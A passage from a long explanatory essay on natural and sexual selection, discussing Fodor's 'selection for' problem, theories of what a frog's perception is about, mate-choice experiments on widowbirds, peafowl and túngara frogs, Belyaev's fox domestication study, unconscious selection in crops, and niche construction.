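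He also doubts that we can rely on what breeders tell us. A breeder who sincerely says he selects for curly tails may, without noticing, prefer the larger curly tails. To find out, we would have to run an experiment to see whether he still chose curly tails when they were small, which is the same test that separates traits in nature.

Harnad concedes more than he needs to when he calls the principle of natural selection nearly a tautology. Some traits are heritable and affect how many offspring an animal leaves, and these facts could have been otherwise. But he is right that the principle doesn't identify the successful trait in any particular case, and that this is a reason to do experiments.

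### Traits that never come apart

Fodor's question becomes harder when two properties always occur together in real environments. Although the small balls were always green, we could paint them another colour. But if we dye a polar bear green, it loses both its whiteness and its match with the snow, so we can't tell which loss hurt it. Blackburn answered by looking at ptarmigan and mountain hares, which change colour with the seasons. Camouflage helps them all year, whereas whiteness helps only when there is snow.

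Lewens thought selection can be for both whiteness and camouflage, because polar bears match their surroundings by being white, so the two are stages of one explanation. Two other correspondents, the biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher, agreed that it is hopeless to look for a notion of selection that distinguishes every trait from every other. But biologists can still make the distinctions that matter. For example, even if all the palest bears had happened to be born on Thursdays, their day of birth would have played no part in their success.

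Some properties necessarily occur together. Every flat figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa. If an animal did better because it could recognise such figures, no experiment could show that selection was for recognising the sides rather than the angles. This hardly matters for biology, but a person can think about the sides of a triangle without thinking about its angles, so a theory that derives the content of thoughts from selection needs some further difference to distinguish the two.

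The frog case poses a different problem, which remains even after we separate the properties. Suppose we give one group of frogs only inedible moving pellets. They would snap at the pellets and starve. Another group, placed among pale, motionless insects, would also starve, because they wouldn't snap at the insects even though these are good to eat. Frogs' success therefore depended on both the look of the specks and the food inside them, so we would conclude from the experiment that selection was for both.

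The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Karen Neander with a longer chain of effects. A changed form of haemoglobin lets antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can graze on higher ground, where richer grass makes them healthier and they leave more young. Selection was for all of these effects, and we can explain why the haemoglobin spread without singling one out. But when a frog snaps at a pellet, its perception is presumably either right or wrong, so we need to know which link in the chain it is about.

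### What the frog's perception is about

Ruth Millikan's answer depends on how the frog uses the signal from its eyes. The signal triggers a mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and selection kept this mechanism because it brought in food. It did so only when the signal coincided with food, so on this view the signal means that there is frog food in that place, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Similarly, a beaver's tail splash means danger because other beavers gain by diving only if there is danger.

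Neander looks at what produces the signal. The frog's eyes respond to things that are small, dark and moving. They don't respond to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. On her theory, the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and the frog is right about the pellet. Frogs can still be wrong in other ways. For example, those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

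Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement with an invented creature, the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation enabled them to detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept the kimu away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's state means that there are fewer snorf about. Pietroski thinks this is absurd, because kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to see a red flag. On Neander's theory, they perceive red.

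Each theory gives a definite answer, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that both can deal with Fodor's frog. But they give different answers from the same history of selection, so that history alone can't settle what the frog perceives. We also need a reason to look at the signal's user or at its producer. Neander's reason is that the contents her theory assigns fit the way scientists explain vision, which doesn't come from natural selection.

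Dennett thought it harmless if nothing settles whether the frog perceives flies, food or specks, and his dispute with Millikan was partly about this. Bergman agreed with him in 2021 and compared the frog's case to ordinary vagueness. A frog does so little with its perception that there may be nothing more to know about what it perceives. Bergman also argued that human beliefs and desires need not be vague in this way, which seems plausible, since we can refuse to eat a pellet that looks like a fly and say why.

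The philosopher Alex Rosenberg goes much further, concluding that brain states have no determinate content at all, in people as well as in frogs. He agrees with Fodor that natural selection can't distinguish finely enough to give our thoughts exact contents. Fodor took this as a reason to doubt Darwin, because he was certain that thoughts have such contents. Rosenberg rejects exact contents instead, because he is certain that Darwin was right and that no other natural process could have given brain states their contents.

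The conclusion is consistent but very hard to accept. If no thought is determinately about natural selection, it is unclear what Rosenberg believes when he believes his own theory. The conclusion also depends on the premise that only selection could fix the content of a thought. Bennett's method, which looks at everything else an animal does, is a reason to doubt that premise.

Christie, Brusse and colleagues give a separate reason to be careful about deriving content from selection. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, they argue that the effect selection favoured often doesn't explain why a trait exists. It does in simple cases, where the environment stays uniform, but a trait's spread often changes how useful the trait is. A full explanation then has to include this feedback, which a statement of the trait's function leaves out. Christie and colleagues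 think the simple assumptions are least likely to hold in the evolution of representation, where philosophers rely on them most.

### Selection by mates and predators

In the London Review of Books, Fodor imagines that all the big tails a "Miss Peacock" has met are colourful, and vice versa. He says selection then can't distinguish the two traits, although we can, because we have minds. The example is odd because the peahen is doing the selecting, and she may have a mind too.

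If Fodor's argument were sound, a peahen who wanted a mate with a big tail would select for size, because she would be an agent with something in mind, but a frost couldn't select for anything. That is close to Noble's view that only organisms that choose really select. Fodor, however, makes an exception only for cases like Granny's.

For Fodor, the peahen wouldn't have to be conscious to select for a trait. He says that Granny could be a robot without conscious thoughts, provided that she selected with some end in view. The clockwork peahen might therefore select for a trait too, if it had ends. Jablonka and Ginsburg disagree with him, because they think mental selection requires felt desires.

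However, a limited mind may not settle the question. If a peahen has only ever seen big, colourful tails, she may never have formed a preference for size over colour. We could show her a big dull tail and a small bright one. If she goes to the big one, size probably made the difference before, even though she had never had to choose between the two. But the same test would work on a clockwork peahen with no goals, so the response to tails settles the matter whether or not there is a mind behind it.

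Minds can also be mistaken about what they select for. Suppose Granny wants zinnias that will sell, and she keeps seed from the red ones because she wrongly believes buyers prefer red. In Fodor's sense she selects for market value, because that is what she has in mind. In Sober's sense there is selection for redness, since redness causes a plant to leave descendants in her garden. We need Sober's sense to predict what her zinnias will look like in ten years, and Fodor's to describe what she was trying to do.

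What a predator intends to catch can also differ from what its hunting selects for. Fodor was willing to suppose that a frog intends to catch flies. If so, it would want a pale fly as much as a dark one. But its eyes miss the pale fly, which survives and breeds. So selection among the flies is for being pale, or for keeping still, whatever the frog intends. We can work this out without deciding between Millikan and Neander.

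The same holds for peahens. Suppose their taste for big tails spread because big-tailed males father healthy chicks. On Millikan's theory, a peahen looking at such a male might be perceiving a healthy father, while on Neander's she would perceive only a big tail. If she mates with an unhealthy male that has an enormous tail, she has made a mistake according to Millikan but has seen him correctly according to Neander. On either theory, any sons who inherit his tail will have an advantage with peahens like her.

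## Do mates and predators choose for reasons?

Wallace wanted to remove the imaginary chooser from natural selection. He also objected to the animal choosers in Darwin's theory of sexual selection, because he thought Darwin credited animals with too much mind. According to Desmond's *Sexual Selection, Aesthetic Choice, and Agency*, Wallace regarded beauty, taste and choice as exclusively human. He accepted that showy males might mate more often, but only because their ornaments went along with "health, vigor, and general fitness to survive". On this view, the peahen needs only a mechanism that certain sights trigger automatically.

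Darwin sometimes claimed less than Wallace feared. In *Back to the Basics of Mate Choice*, Rodríguez finds two ideas in the *Descent*. Sometimes Darwin meant only that certain males excite a female more than others do, and he thought it "not probable that she consciously deliberates". Elsewhere he suggested that birdsong gives female birds much the same emotions that music gives us, though weaker ones.

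The mechanism behind mere excitement could be very simple. Rodríguez cites evidence that five neurons are enough to make a filter that responds only to a certain rhythm in a call. An animal with such a filter would approach some males and ignore others, which is enough for mate choice as Shuker and Kvarnemo define it. To answer Wallace, we need evidence that a female chooses for a reason of her own, meaning that something she wants and something she perceives together explain which male she takes. If the sight of a long tail triggers her response the way pepper triggers a sneeze, she isn't choosing for a reason.

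### Widowbirds with altered tails

The male long-tailed widowbird is a small black bird of African grassland with a tail up to half a metre long. The Swedish biologist Malte Andersson wanted to know whether the tail had evolved because females preferred it. He first thought of experimenting on peacocks, but the ones he found in Sri Lanka lived in jungle with elephants and wild buffalo, he said in an interview (Sridhar 2017, *Revisiting Andersson 1982*). He went to the Kenyan highlands instead and used superglue to alter the tails of male widowbirds.

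According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, Andersson sorted 36 territorial males into nine matched groups of four. In each group he cut one male's tail to about 15 cm and glued the feathers to a second male's tail, lengthening it by about 25 cm. He cut the third male's tail and glued it back at its original length, in case the operation itself made a difference. The fourth got only a leg ring. He then counted the nests containing eggs or young in each territory, since females nest on the territory of the male they choose.

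The four groups of males had done about equally well before the operation. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, found little sign that long tails help males intimidate each other. Males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others did, and the operation did not noticeably change how often males displayed or clashed with their neighbours. Female choice therefore seems to explain the difference in new nests. Andersson had no way of testing paternity in 1982, so we know where females settled but not who fathered every chick.

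This is a real version of the fox experiment, and it shows selection for tail length among the widowbirds. It is much weaker evidence about what the females wanted. They favoured tails longer than males normally grow, which would fit equally well with a desire for the longest tail available or an automatic response that gets stronger with length.

### Desmond's test for a genuine choice

Desmond tries to say what evidence would distinguish the two. He takes agency to mean deliberation, in which an animal weighs several considerations against each other and decides for itself what to do. He doesn't count pursuing a goal as enough, because natural selection can build a mechanism that does that.

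A peahen may have at least seven things to weigh: the number, density, colour and iridescence of the eyespots, the length and symmetry of the train, and how fast the male vibrates his feathers. We can represent each possible peacock as a point in a seven-dimensional space. The peahen's behaviour divides this space into males she would accept and males she would reject. We can also divide it by grouping males that would leave her with equally many descendants. If the two divisions match, past selection is enough to explain her preferences. If she distinguishes between males that are equal in fitness, Desmond thinks we have some reason to credit her with the decision.

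The best evidence comes from experiments by Roslyn Dakin and Robert Montgomerie, which Desmond describes. When they removed 20 eyespots from peacocks' trains, the males' mating success fell sharply, although ordinary variation in eyespot number makes little difference. They also put stickers over the coloured parts of the eyespots. Males with white stickers never mated, and those with black stickers mated only once in total. Peahens visited the males with black stickers as often as they visited unaltered males, but then turned them down. They visited the males with white stickers less often, probably because the white was visible from a distance.

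So a peacock needs eyespots of roughly the normal number and colours, but having them doesn't guarantee success. In another population, with 34 territorial males, one male copulated nine times in about five weeks, three times as often as the runner-up. Nobody found out what was special about him. Desmond infers that peahens weigh combinations of features that biologists have not yet identified.

For *aesthetic* agency, Desmond also requires preferences to be finer than we would expect if females simply sought the most pleasure. His example is the great argus, a pheasant whose intricately shaded eyespots astonished Darwin. Much simpler spots would presumably have given the same pleasure. Desmond admits that it is somewhat anthropomorphic to call this standard beyond pleasure "beauty", since we do so partly because we find the same feathers beautiful.

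The peahens' visits to the males with black stickers are good evidence that they gather information before they decide. The claim that the preferred males are no fitter than the rest is much weaker, because we can't establish it if we don't know which combinations peahens prefer. Desmond acknowledges that there may be a hidden match between preference and fitness, but argues that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in one. We could instead leave the question open until someone identifies the cues.

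The test also fails to separate deliberate choice from automatic choice. A clockwork peahen with seven sensors and arbitrary settings would distinguish between equally fit males without deliberating. A peahen that thought hard about every male and always picked the fittest would look like an automaton on this test. A mismatch with fitness shows that selection has not fixed every detail of a preference, but the remaining details need not come from the animal's thinking.

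### Where the preferences come from

Biologists have several explanations of why females have the preferences they do, and most of them require very little of the female.

According to the honest-signal explanation, ornaments indicate a male's quality. But if sickly males could cheat by growing fine tails, females would gain nothing by preferring them. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments stay honest because they are handicaps that only males in good condition can bear. Evidence from peafowl gives this some support, since males with many eyespots had lower levels of a type of white blood cell that rises with infection. But Rodríguez describes the links between ornaments and quality as weak on average across species. The link can also be reversed. In *Oral parasites alter male advertisement signals and female mate choice*, female green treefrogs preferred the calls of males with five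 to eight parasites to those of uninfected males.

Ronald Fisher's runaway process can work even if ornaments don't indicate anything. Suppose that many females prefer long tails. A female who mates with a long-tailed male will tend to have long-tailed sons. Other females will prefer those sons, so she will have more grandchildren. Her descendants also tend to inherit her preference, so the preference and the tail spread together, and each makes the other more advantageous. Fisher wrote in 1930, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Sexual selection*, that without any check the speed of the process would be proportional to the development already attained. The ornament would therefore grow exponentially until its disadvantages stopped it.

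The sensory-bias explanation holds that the preference came first and evolved for some other purpose. Female water mites, for instance, hunt tiny crustaceans called copepods by sensing their vibrations in the water. Desmond describes how courting males vibrate their legs at the same frequency as copepods. The female turns and clutches at the male, who then deposits his sperm packets in front of her. Hungry females respond much more than well-fed ones.

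Widowbirds may have a bias of this kind too. Gibson's *Exaggerated Traits and Breeding Success in Widowbirds* describes a later experiment by Sarah Pryke and Staffan Andersson on the red-shouldered widowbird, whose males have short tails. The researchers shortened some males' tails and lengthened others, a few of them enormously. Females showed a general bias towards long tails. They can therefore prefer a long tail even though males of their species don't grow one, but they could also have inherited the bias from a long-tailed ancestor.

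None of these explanations requires the female to represent health, grandchildren or any other benefit of her choice. A preference for healthy males can spread if females respond to some trait that healthy males have. The runaway process requires only that daughters inherit the response. If the female mite represents anything at first, she probably mistakes the male for food.

The ornithologist Richard Prum makes a stronger claim, which does require something to go on in the female's mind. He thinks that animals experience beauty subjectively and that arbitrary ornaments evolve because females enjoy them. But Desmond points out that Prum relies on mathematical versions of Fisher's runaway process, which would work equally well if females felt nothing, so Prum needs other support for his claim about enjoyment. Desmond also objects that a runaway process, like a fashion, could make even an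 ugly trait desirable. This is a problem for the idea that beauty is an objective standard, but hardly for Prum's claim that females enjoy what they choose.

Rodríguez thinks choosiness can evolve even if no male is better than another. Females typically benefit from fewer matings than males do. Females therefore need a strong motivation to mate that only some males can arouse, and males compete to arouse it. Rodríguez regards the sense of beauty as a feeling that rewards an animal for attending to attractive things, and would extend it to any animal whose feelings guide its decisions. This account gives the feeling a function, but researchers would still have to show that a particular female has it.

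The explanations are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same preference. *Sexual selection and mate choice in evolutionary psychology* (Haufe 2007) makes this point about research on humans. If women prefer men with symmetrical bodies, it may be because symmetry indicates good genes, or because people like symmetry in whatever they look at. A finding consistent with both explanations doesn't support one over the other. Andersson's experiment has the same limit, as he told Sridhar, because it wasn't designed to find out why females like long tails.

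Even a complete evolutionary explanation of a female's preference wouldn't settle whether she chooses for a reason. A female widowbird's taste for long tails could have spread through a mindless process, and she could still pick a particular male because she wants a long-tailed mate.

### Blue jays and digital moths

Predators, unlike mates, select against what they find. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, tested how this affects prey by training blue jays to search for camouflaged digital moths on a computer screen. Moths that the jays missed were more likely to leave offspring, which inherited their patterns with some variation, so the moth population could evolve under selection by real birds.

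In a 1998 experiment, Bond and Kamil used three fixed types of moth, one better camouflaged than the others. All three types persisted, and the best camouflaged became the most common. In their 2002 experiment, the moths' patterns could evolve. Over the generations, the moths became harder to see and more varied. Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Bond and Kamil 2002*, attributes both changes to frequency-dependent predation, in which predators attack the common forms disproportionately often.

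A likely reason is that searching for two camouflaged patterns at once is harder than searching for one. Suppose a jay looking for stripes finds half of 80 striped moths but only a quarter of 20 spotted ones. That leaves 40 striped and 15 spotted, so the spotted share rises from 20% to 27%. If spotted moths later become common, the jay will start looking for spots, and the advantage will shift back to striped moths.

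We can learn more about the jay's mind from this than about the widowbird's from the nests. Whether the jay spots a moth depends on which moths it has been finding, as well as on the moth in front of it. The bird seems to retain some information about what to look for, and it is natural to call this a representation of its prey. Even if recent successes merely make certain visual circuits more sensitive, as a skeptic could say, those circuits would still contain information that the bird uses to get food.

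The jay presumably wants food, and looking for the most common moths is a good way to get it. So the jay may well hunt these moths for a reason, even though the result, as with the stick insects, is prey that is harder to find.

### The frogs and the third call

Male túngara frogs call to attract females, who generally prefer low calls repeated quickly. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan made three artificial calls, A, B and C, that differed in pitch and speed, and watched which loudspeaker each female hopped towards. B was the quickest, A was intermediate, and C was attractively low but slow, according to Science News' *Decoy switches frogs’ mating call preference*. In some tests C came from the ceiling, where females could hear it but not reach it.

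Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, lists the results:

| Test | Share choosing A | Share choosing B | Share choosing C | Number of females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 37% | 63% | not played | 118 |
| A against C | 84% | not played | 16% | 90 |
| B against C | not played | 69% | 31% | 90 |
| All three within reach | 55% | 28% | 17% | 40 |
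| All three, but C on the ceiling | 61% | 39% | out of reach | 79 |

When females choose between two options at a time, they prefer B to A and prefer both to C, so their preferences form a consistent ranking. But when all three are present, more females choose A than B.

Lea and Ryan (2015), in *Irrational mate choice*, say that this violates regularity, the rule that adding another option should not change the relative strength of two preferences. If C had taken its 17% from A and B in proportion to their earlier shares, B would have kept about 52% of the females and A about 31%, but A got 55%.

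This would be odd even if females disagreed about the calls. Suppose each female has her own ranking and always goes to the call she ranks highest. Any female who picks A out of all three must rank A above B, so she would also have picked A if C had been absent. Adding C should therefore have left A's share at 37% or lowered it, apart from chance differences between the groups of females. Instead, it rose to 55%, and to 61% when C was only a sound from the ceiling.

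People do the same thing. In Lea and Ryan's example, a car buyer leans towards a cheap car over a more expensive one that uses less fuel. The salesperson then mentions a third car that also uses little fuel but costs far more than either. The buyer doesn't want the third car, but chooses the second, which now looks like a sensible compromise. Psychologists call this the decoy effect.

*Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog's mate preference* (2015), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, raises some doubts. In one of the two set-ups, the females' preference for B over A was not statistically significant before the decoy was added, so strictly speaking the decoy created a preference there rather than reversing one. But the shift towards A was highly significant in both. The post also suggests that the decoy may change how clearly the females hear the other calls,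 in which case the result would be about hearing, not preference.

Unless that is the explanation, some very simple accounts of the frogs' behaviour must be wrong. One proposal was that a female just adds up the acoustic energy in each call. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* found no sign of this in eleven brain regions, though it treats the negative result cautiously. The decoy effect is also evidence against the proposal, because A and B contain the same energy whether or not C is playing. It is evidence against any other rule that scores each call separately, too, so females must somehow be taking the whole set of calls into account.

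### Could the frogs be rational after all?

Natenzon, an economist, thinks so. A female has only a short time to listen and may misjudge the calls, and some pairs are easier to compare than others. If the correct ranking is B > A > C, 37% of females got A and B the wrong way round, but only 16% did so with A and C.

Suppose that a female can tell only that A is better than C and has no idea where B belongs. Three rankings are still possible:

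- B > A > C
- A > B > C
- A > C > B

If they are equally likely, A is the best call in two cases out of three, so she should choose A. In Lea and Ryan's experiment this is a mistake, because B is better. But it is a good policy for a frog that meets males at random and can't compare them all properly. Hearing C gives her information about A, even if she would never mate with C.

This ingenious argument shows that the figures don't prove the frogs irrational, but it doesn't show that the frogs are doing anything like this. Lea has suggested that they may follow a crude rule, such as avoiding the most extreme option, which would save time when predators are about (University of Texas at Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (2015)). Defending the frogs' rationality this way is also risky, because almost any behaviour can look rational if we make enough assumptions about what an animal can't tell.

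An experiment could test the two ideas against each other by letting females listen for longer. If Natenzon is right, the decoy effect should shrink, because a female who has heard enough of B will learn that it is better than A. If she is instead following a fixed rule against extremes, she would keep choosing A.

### Irrational choosers with aims

When we take the intentional stance, we assume that an agent is rational, so one might think that an animal with systematically irrational preferences can't have aims. For example, if we treat a túngara frog as wanting the best call and preferring B, we will predict her choice wrongly once C starts calling.

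But the same argument would show that car buyers have no aims. The buyer in the example wants a car and wants to save both money and fuel. He has no settled view of how much fuel is worth how much money, so the other options on offer can sway him. The frogs may weigh pitch and speed in a similar way. They mostly avoided C, both in pairs and when all three calls were available, so their preferences are at least partly stable. The decoy effect counts against a fixed exchange rate between the two features, but an animal can want both without having one.

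The decoy effect also does not show that an animal has aims. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens told NPR (2015) that it also occurs in hummingbirds, bees and even a slime mould, which was "choosing" where to grow and eat. The rule that the frogs broke is about the proportions in which options are taken, so anything that takes one option or another can break it, whether or not it has a brain.

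This is a problem for Desmond's test. The number of offspring a female gets by mating with A presumably doesn't depend much on whether C is calling nearby. Her preference therefore changes without a matching change in fitness, which Desmond would count as some evidence of agency, although Lea and Ryan count it as irrationality. If the slime mould passes the test for the same reason, the test is too easy to pass.

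How an animal responds to further information matters more. A buyer who works out the fuel costs, or notices the salesperson's trick, can go back to the cheap car, which is partly why we say he chose for a reason and made a mistake. A female frog that returned to B after listening for longer would be doing something similar on a small scale. If further listening never changed her choice, it would be much more tempting to agree with Wallace about frogs. Peahens at least inspect a male before rejecting him.

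## Breeders, farmers and builders: intended and unintended selection

Breeders, unlike peahens, can say what they want in an animal, and some of them write it down. Breeding is therefore the easiest place to find out whether a selector's aim determines what selection produces. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes solely to make them tame.

### Belyaev's foxes

Darwin noticed that domestic animals of quite different species share features that are rare in the wild, such as patchy coats and drooping ears. Biologists now call these features the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that selection for tameness produces all of them, and he tested the idea on silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms, as Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) describe in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal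 Domestication Syndrome*. An experimenter put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear.

*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5% of the male foxes and 20% of the females were selected to breed in each generation. *Human Social Evolution* gives about 10% overall, which roughly agrees with the 12.5% average of those two figures.

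Within about ten generations, Belyaev had the result he was selecting for, foxes that sought out human company. The selected foxes also had much less cortisol, a stress hormone, in their blood, according to the review *Being a Dog*.

In the usual account, Belyaev's foxes also developed floppy ears, curled tails, white patches, a second breeding season and, later, shorter and wider faces. Fodor relied on this account when he wrote that curly tails are merely linked to tameness. If this account is right, Belyaev aimed at only one of the changes, and the rest came from the biology of foxes. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* tameness but only selection *of* white patches.

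### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

Lord and colleagues think the usual story is largely wrong, because Belyaev started with farmed foxes rather than wild ones. Their ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton had bred foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur industry, supplied 65 pairs from one of the island's farms to start the industry in Russia. Researchers examined the mitochondrial DNA of 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment, and all of it was of Canadian origin.

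The islanders had been selecting foxes too. Dalton wanted jet-black fur, Oulton liked white bars on the longer hairs, and breeders on the island deliberately favoured white patches. Some of their adult foxes had floppy ears, and a photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding a calm fox. Lord and colleagues found no record of anyone there deliberately breeding for friendliness, but experts at the time thought that docile foxes had more young. If they were right, a farmer who wanted only fur would still have ended up with calmer foxes.

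This history would also explain why Belyaev's foxes changed so quickly. If some of them already carried genes for calm behaviour, he could select among existing differences instead of waiting for new mutations. In a similar experiment that began with nervous dogs, behaviour changed within three generations. In Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the fox experiment from its start, disputes the criticism. She accepts that some of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful, but says they made up less than 10%.

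Lord and colleagues also collected the published figures for how often the other traits occurred:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

These figures came without any test of statistical significance. Even if we take them at face value, 88% of the selected foxes had no white patches, and floppy ears were extremely rare in both groups. The skulls of the selected foxes did not reliably differ from those of the others.

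Lord and colleagues attribute a trait to selection for tameness only if there is evidence that it appeared or spread quickly once that selection began, that it is significantly more common in the selected animals, and that the tamest individuals are the most likely to have it. None of the foxes' other traits met all three conditions, mostly because nobody had published the comparison between individuals. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' history but calls the conditions too restrictive. That complaint is reasonable for domestic animals in general, since a missing comparison isn't evidence against a link between tameness and other traits, but the foxes still don't prove that the link exists.

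### What else could have spread the white patches

White patches did become more common, perhaps because the same genes affect both fear and coat colour. Chance could also be the cause, since it has a large effect when there are few parents. If only 5 of 100 male cubs and 20 of 100 female cubs go on to breed, gene frequencies drift about as fast as they would with 8 fathers and 8 mothers. (The standard formula is 4 × 5 × 20 / (5 + 20) = 16 parents.) Belyaev's team kept more foxes than this and occasionally brought in others from Siberian fur farms, which would have reduced the effect. But the population had already been reduced to a small number of animals three times, when the Canadian farms were founded, when foxes were exported to Russia and when the experiment started.

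Belyaev's own expectations are another possible cause. He designed the experiment to look for the features on Darwin's list, and the people who scored the foxes for tameness could see their coats. Lord and colleagues suggest that this might have biased the scores and the choice of parents. If so, the team was selecting for white patches while trying to select for tameness, like Harnad's imaginary breeder, who didn't notice that he preferred large tails.

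Some of the other traits may be part of being tame. Foxes raise their tails when they are excited, so a fox that is pleased to see people will often have its tail up. Stress suppresses breeding in captivity, which could explain why the calmer foxes bred over a longer season. According to an early report from the experiment, foxes that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early.

If tameness is partly inherited, knowing what Belyaev wanted is enough to predict that his foxes would become tamer. To predict their colour, we would also need to know about their genes, their ancestors, their luck and perhaps the habits of the people who judged them.

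### Seeds that stay on the plant

Early farmers changed their crops at least as much as Belyaev changed his foxes, and they may not have been trying to. Wild cereals spread by dropping their ripe seeds, while domestic cereals keep theirs and depend on people to sow them.

The change could have happened without anyone wanting it. Suppose that in 1% of the plants in a field, a mutation keeps the seeds attached. By the time people cut the ripe ears, the ordinary plants have dropped half their seeds, so the harvest contains twice as much seed from each mutant plant as from each ordinary one. If people sow only seed from the harvest, on fresh ground, the ratio of mutants to ordinary plants doubles every year. Mutants make up 2% of the plants after one harvest, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. Real fields would have changed more slowly, since some fallen seed sprouts too.

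The harvesters in this example want food, and they needn't have noticed that some plants hold their seeds while others scatter theirs. If they had instead shaken the ripe ears over a basket, they would have collected mostly loose seed, and sowing it would have favoured the plants that scatter. People with the same aim could therefore have pushed the crop in opposite directions by using different harvesting methods.

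*Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops* (Kluyver, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calls this "unconscious selection", but uses the term more broadly than Darwin did. Darwin's pointer-keeper picks the dogs he likes best, while Kluyver and colleagues also include cases in which nobody picks individual plants and the selection comes from cutting, sowing or crowding. Researchers disagree about how much of domestication happened this way. Abbo and colleagues argue that hunter-gatherers knew plants very well, understood the value of choosing which ones to grow, and deliberately bred many of the features now found in crops.

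### Vegetables with bigger seeds

This dispute is hard to settle with cereals. Domestic grains are bigger than wild ones, but anyone who eats grain has a reason to prefer big grains, so deliberate and unintended selection predict the same result. Kluyver and colleagues therefore looked at vegetables. A farmer who wants better carrots or lettuces will look at the roots or leaves and has little reason to care about the seeds, except perhaps that big ones are easier to sow.

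One study compared the seeds of traditional varieties with those of their closest wild relatives in seven crops. Farmers grow beet, carrot, lettuce and parsnip from seed, but they grow potato, sweet potato and cassava from tubers or cuttings and rarely if ever plant the seeds. In all seven, the domestic seeds were heavier on average, by between 20% and about two and a half times. The difference was statistically significant in every crop except beet and parsnip. If domestication had no effect, the chance that the domestic seeds would be heavier in all seven crops would be (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128.

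Almost all the seeds came from plants grown in similar conditions in gardens or glasshouses, so better soil in farmers' fields doesn't explain the result. Some of the "wild" plants may have descended from escaped crops, but that would have made the difference look smaller than it is. A more serious worry is that people may once have grown carrots and lettuces for their seeds. Kluyver and colleagues think this was a negligible part of those crops' history, and there is no sign of it in the other five.

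They suggest two ways in which the seeds could have become larger. One is that farmers may have chosen plants with bigger roots, leaves or tubers, and bigger plants tend to have bigger seeds. In potatoes, for example, seed weight is genetically correlated with tuber yield. A farmer who keeps the best potatoes would then be selecting intentionally for tubers and increasing seed size without intending to.

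The other is that stray seedlings came up among the crop and farmers later used some of them for planting. A seedling from a big seed starts with more food, and it needs a good start when its neighbours are growing from tubers, which hold many times more food. In this case, competition in the field favours big seeds. The farmer made the field but didn't choose between the seedlings at that stage.

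Kluyver and colleagues conclude that unintended selection probably explains at least part of the increase in seed size in grain crops too. The seeds of domestic cereals and pulses range from 14% heavier to 15 times heavier than those of their wild relatives, and the figures for vegetables fall within that range. However, the increase was significantly larger overall in crops grown for their seeds. People deliberately choosing big grains could explain the difference, but so could the effects of harvesting and processing, or the fact that grain crops grow from seed every year, which gives selection more opportunities. *Long and attenuated*, which compares the domestication of seed crops and fruit trees, also concludes that grain size mostly increased gradually through unconscious selection.

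The vegetables show that farmers could enlarge seeds without aiming to, but they don't show that the first grain farmers had no such aim. We can't infer that people aimed for a result they brought about just because it would have been useful to them.

### From a beaver's dam to changed selection

A farmer's field is an example of niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection that acts on them or on others. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues debate how much this matters to evolutionary theory. Laland is a leading advocate of the idea, and his four co-authors are sceptics.

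Both sides often use beavers as an example. When a beaver dams a stream, it creates a pond, which changes how plant matter decays, how nutrients move and which species can live there. Beavers around a pond face different dangers and opportunities from beavers on an open stream, so traits that were useless before may help them survive. A slightly better swimmer, for example, might gain more than it would have in shallow water. If swimming ability is partly inherited, later generations will swim better. Beaver families can maintain a dam for longer than any one beaver lives, so the young inherit a pond as well as their parents' genes. Advocates call this ecological inheritance.

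*The niche construction perspective*, on the advocates' website, lists three things a biologist has to establish. The organism must significantly change its surroundings, the change must alter selection on some population, and that population must evolve detectably in response. Seeing a beaver dam establishes the first but not the other two.

Sceptics think the established theory is already sufficient. Richard Dawkins counts a dam as part of the beaver's "extended phenotype", meaning that it is an effect of the beaver's genes, just as its tail is. Genes for good dam-building spread because beavers with good dams leave more young. Laland replies that this account directs attention to how dam-building evolved and away from how the pond then affects the beaver's other traits and its distant descendants. The two accounts are compatible, and the sceptics accept that researchers may not have studied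 the effects of dams enough.

Beavers don't need to know about these effects to cause them. Whether a beaver wants a pond or only wants to finish the dam, the selection on its descendants' swimming would be the same. Some animals even change selection on unrelated species. Nile monitors lay their eggs in termite mounds, where the termites keep the temperature steady. The mounds presumably affect which lizard eggs hatch, but nobody would say that the termites intend this.

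### Measuring the effect of nests and burrows

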